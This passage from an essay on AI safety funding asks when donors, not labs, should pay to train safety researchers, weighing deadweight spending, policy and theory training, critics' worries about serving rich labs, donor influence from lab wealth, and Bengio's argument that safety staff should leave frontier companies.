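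Bergal recognises that the argument depends on how easily people can change others' careers, and offers surveys and career histories as evidence that they can. Bergal also argues that many recent hires at research organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, could do more good by founding or joining organisations that bring people into the field. So the funder's case for training can hold even if a job at a lab isn't the best outcome, but only if recruits eventually do something valuable besides recruiting others.

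### Safety as a public benefit

Donors might have a reason to pay even if nobody ever changed jobs, because a lab can't charge everyone who benefits from a lower risk of disaster. Let *c* be the cost of training someone, *L* its value to the lab, and *S* its value to society, including the lab. A donor fills a gap only if

*L* < *c* < *S*

If *L* is above *c*, the lab has reason to pay and the donation is likely to be deadweight. If *S* is below *c*, nobody should pay. Strictly speaking, *L* should also include anything the trainee and other employers would contribute. The invented figures below, in thousands of dollars, assume training costs 50.

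| Subject of the training | *L* | *S* | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making models cheaper to run | 200 | 200 | The lab |
| Safeguards a lab needs before it can release a model | 80 | 400 | The lab |
| Theory that no lab plans to use | 10 | 150 | A donor |
| A badly chosen safety project | 5 | 30 | Nobody |

The safeguards are worth five times as much to society as to the lab, but a donor who pays for the training adds nothing if the lab would have paid for it anyway. People who argue for donations often show only that safety benefits the public (*S* is greater than *L*). They also need to show that the lab wouldn't pay for the training itself (*L* is less than *c*).

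Former lab employees offer some evidence that *L* is too low. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton's time on that team makes this informed testimony, but it concerns safety in general, not training. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund adds that labs have reason to prefer safety work that improves their finances.

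A lab that trains people may still stop at 50 fellows, even if society would gain from 100, because it runs out of good projects and the next 50 would be worth less to it than they cost. A donor who funds the second 50 adds to the field, but one who trains 50 people before the lab has decided how many to take may end up paying for those the lab would have trained anyway. It is hard to tell from outside which of these a donor is doing.

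A donor could also cover only the part of the cost that the lab won't pay, but a lab that expects this has an incentive to understate how much the training is worth to it.

### Training for work that labs don't need

The condition is easiest to meet when the trainee is unlikely to work for a lab, and government is probably the clearest case. Organisations MATS interviewed said that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make rules. People learn much of this only by working in government, so MATS suggests placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. A lab gains little from a better-informed regulator, and may lose if the regulator becomes stricter. It might still hire that person later as a policy adviser, so *L* is not always zero.

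Governments can also pay for their own training. The former Presidential Management Fellowship in the United States tested graduates of any subject and placed those who passed in federal agencies for two paid years. A donor-funded policy fellowship has less deadweight when no such scheme exists. Experienced officials are also available, although some AI safety organisations seem reluctant to use them. One person with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, said several people in the field had told them that former government employees were too rigid for AI work.

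The calculation is different for non-profits, because donors usually pay for their staff as well as for fellowships. If a fellowship trains someone whom a non-profit would otherwise have trained itself, one donor saves another donor money and no lab benefits. That spending is still deadweight for the first donor, but the money stays in the field. The fellowship fills a real training gap when a non-profit can't raise the money or spare the mentors.

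Research that labs don't want also fits the condition. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists alignment theory, robustness to deliberate attacks, and interpretability work on small models as examples, and argues that labs later adopted some methods developed outside them. Parts of this list are now out of date, since labs recruit interpretability researchers and defending models against attack is part of what Anthropic pays its fellows to do. Theory still looks neglected, since Anthropic's fellowship tracks leave it out.

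A shortage of workers doesn't by itself mean that donors should pay to train them. Nearly half of the lab jobs on one widely used careers board called for skills in information security, and few AI safety programmes teach them. But labs need those skills to protect their own models, so *L* is probably well above *c*. Regulators need some of the same skills and have much less money, so a donor could sensibly pay to train security specialists for regulators and leave labs to train their own.

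### Recruiting for rich companies

Some critics think fellowships mostly serve the labs. One online commenter wrote that a sceptic might say MATS mainly recruits and trains people to work for labs, so it is unclear why scarce donations should make hiring easier for "extremely well resourced companies". The commenter also worried that funders, labs and social prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area push new organisations towards work the labs like.

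MATS replied that it chooses mentors with different views, puts people who disagree with each other on the committee that selects mentors, and requires everyone to declare conflicts of interest. It expected more variety as the field grew. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about prestige, but it doesn't explain why donors should pay. Kidd came closer in an earlier comment, arguing that without MATS, organisations would struggle to grow even with extra money. Labs can't quickly hire researchers who don't exist, but they can pay to train them, as Anthropic has since done.

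MATS responded earlier to the concern that the field had too few jobs for its graduates by saying that three of them had already started teams or organisations that could hire others. This also weakens the criticism that MATS only supplies staff to labs, though founders are a small share of its graduates.

People who build training programmes share some of the critics' concerns. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026) describes mentoring fellows who care little about catastrophic risk and choose a lab over a research organisation as an inefficient use of mentors' time. It suggests teaching fellows more about why the risks matter, but leaves open whether this would help. Another of its complaints is that some people go from one fellowship to the next without taking a job.

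A more serious objection is that training could speed up the development of dangerous AI. One defence, with invented numbers, is that if 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that adds 500 to each side improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. Someone from MATS suggested that one extra safety researcher might offset as many as 100 more capabilities researchers, which would make the programme's record look very good. But this figure is a guess, and the defence holds only if the ratio matters more than the pace of progress. If faster progress leaves less time for safety work, adding 500 people to each side could do harm.

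Another commenter argued that earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk had helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had therefore probably done more harm than good. Others replied that the same efforts created the community that works on these risks, and that without it the world would be less prepared for them. One of them proposed judging each programme by whether it sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or to places that reward helping others understand it. By that test, two fellowships with the same placement rate could have opposite effects.

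### Donors whose money comes from labs

Donors and labs overlap. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, with each holding about 1.8%, the pledges came to roughly $38 billion. They are not legally binding, and their value moves with the company's. Other employees have pledged shares too. The OpenAI Foundation's money also depends on OpenAI's value.

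If this wealth pays for fellowships, a lab's owners will be paying for some of its recruits' training. That makes the arrangement fairer, but not necessarily more effective. The owners have promised to give the money away, so if they fund training that the lab would otherwise have paid for, they have less to spend elsewhere. The lab's shareholders would in effect get back a little of what they gave to charity.

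Critics worry more about influence. Donors who made their money at Anthropic may favour technical research over campaigns to regulate or stop AI development, even if they don't intend to protect the company. This isn't certain, because Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree about many things. New donors could also support what large foundations avoid. For example, individuals can fund political campaigns, which Good Ventures can't do because it is a private foundation.

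The new money may also make the critics' point about scarce donations less important. By one estimate from early 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide worked as AI safety grantmakers, and some had seen good proposals wait or fail because nobody had time to assess them. If money becomes plentiful while mentors and grantmakers stay scarce, the main drawback of training people for labs is that it takes up mentors' time, rather than money for stipends.

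### Whether a safety post at a lab does good

All of this assumes that a safety researcher at a lab is worth having. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges safety-minded staff to quit. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argues that the companies' safety work does too little to slow a dangerous race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

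Bengio has a stake in this because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is building its own AI and wants to hire the people who leave. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to that work. Still, a commenter under Bergal's article had already made a similar point, hoping that recruitment efforts would produce few new lab employees and calling that "a plus not a minus".

If Bengio is right, *S* could be close to zero, or even negative, for a fellow who joins a lab. If it is negative, the worst outcome would be a grant that added a researcher to a lab, and deadweight would be one of the better outcomes, because a grant that changed nobody's career would at least do no harm. Evaluators who count every lab placement as a success assume the opposite, usually without arguing for it. Many people at the labs disagree with Bengio, and a safety team that catches a dangerous fault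 before release could be worth far more than its members' training cost. Nobody has measured the effect of one more safety researcher at a lab.

General training makes the choice of first employer less final. Benton took skills from Anthropic's safety team to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, so a non-profit gained from experience that a lab had paid for. Donors who share Bengio's view could try to make such moves easier by funding salaries at places like METR. Kidd says most jobs there already pay more than $300,000, but few other non-profits can offer that much, and a researcher with a mortgage and valuable shares in a lab may find it hard to leave for half the pay.
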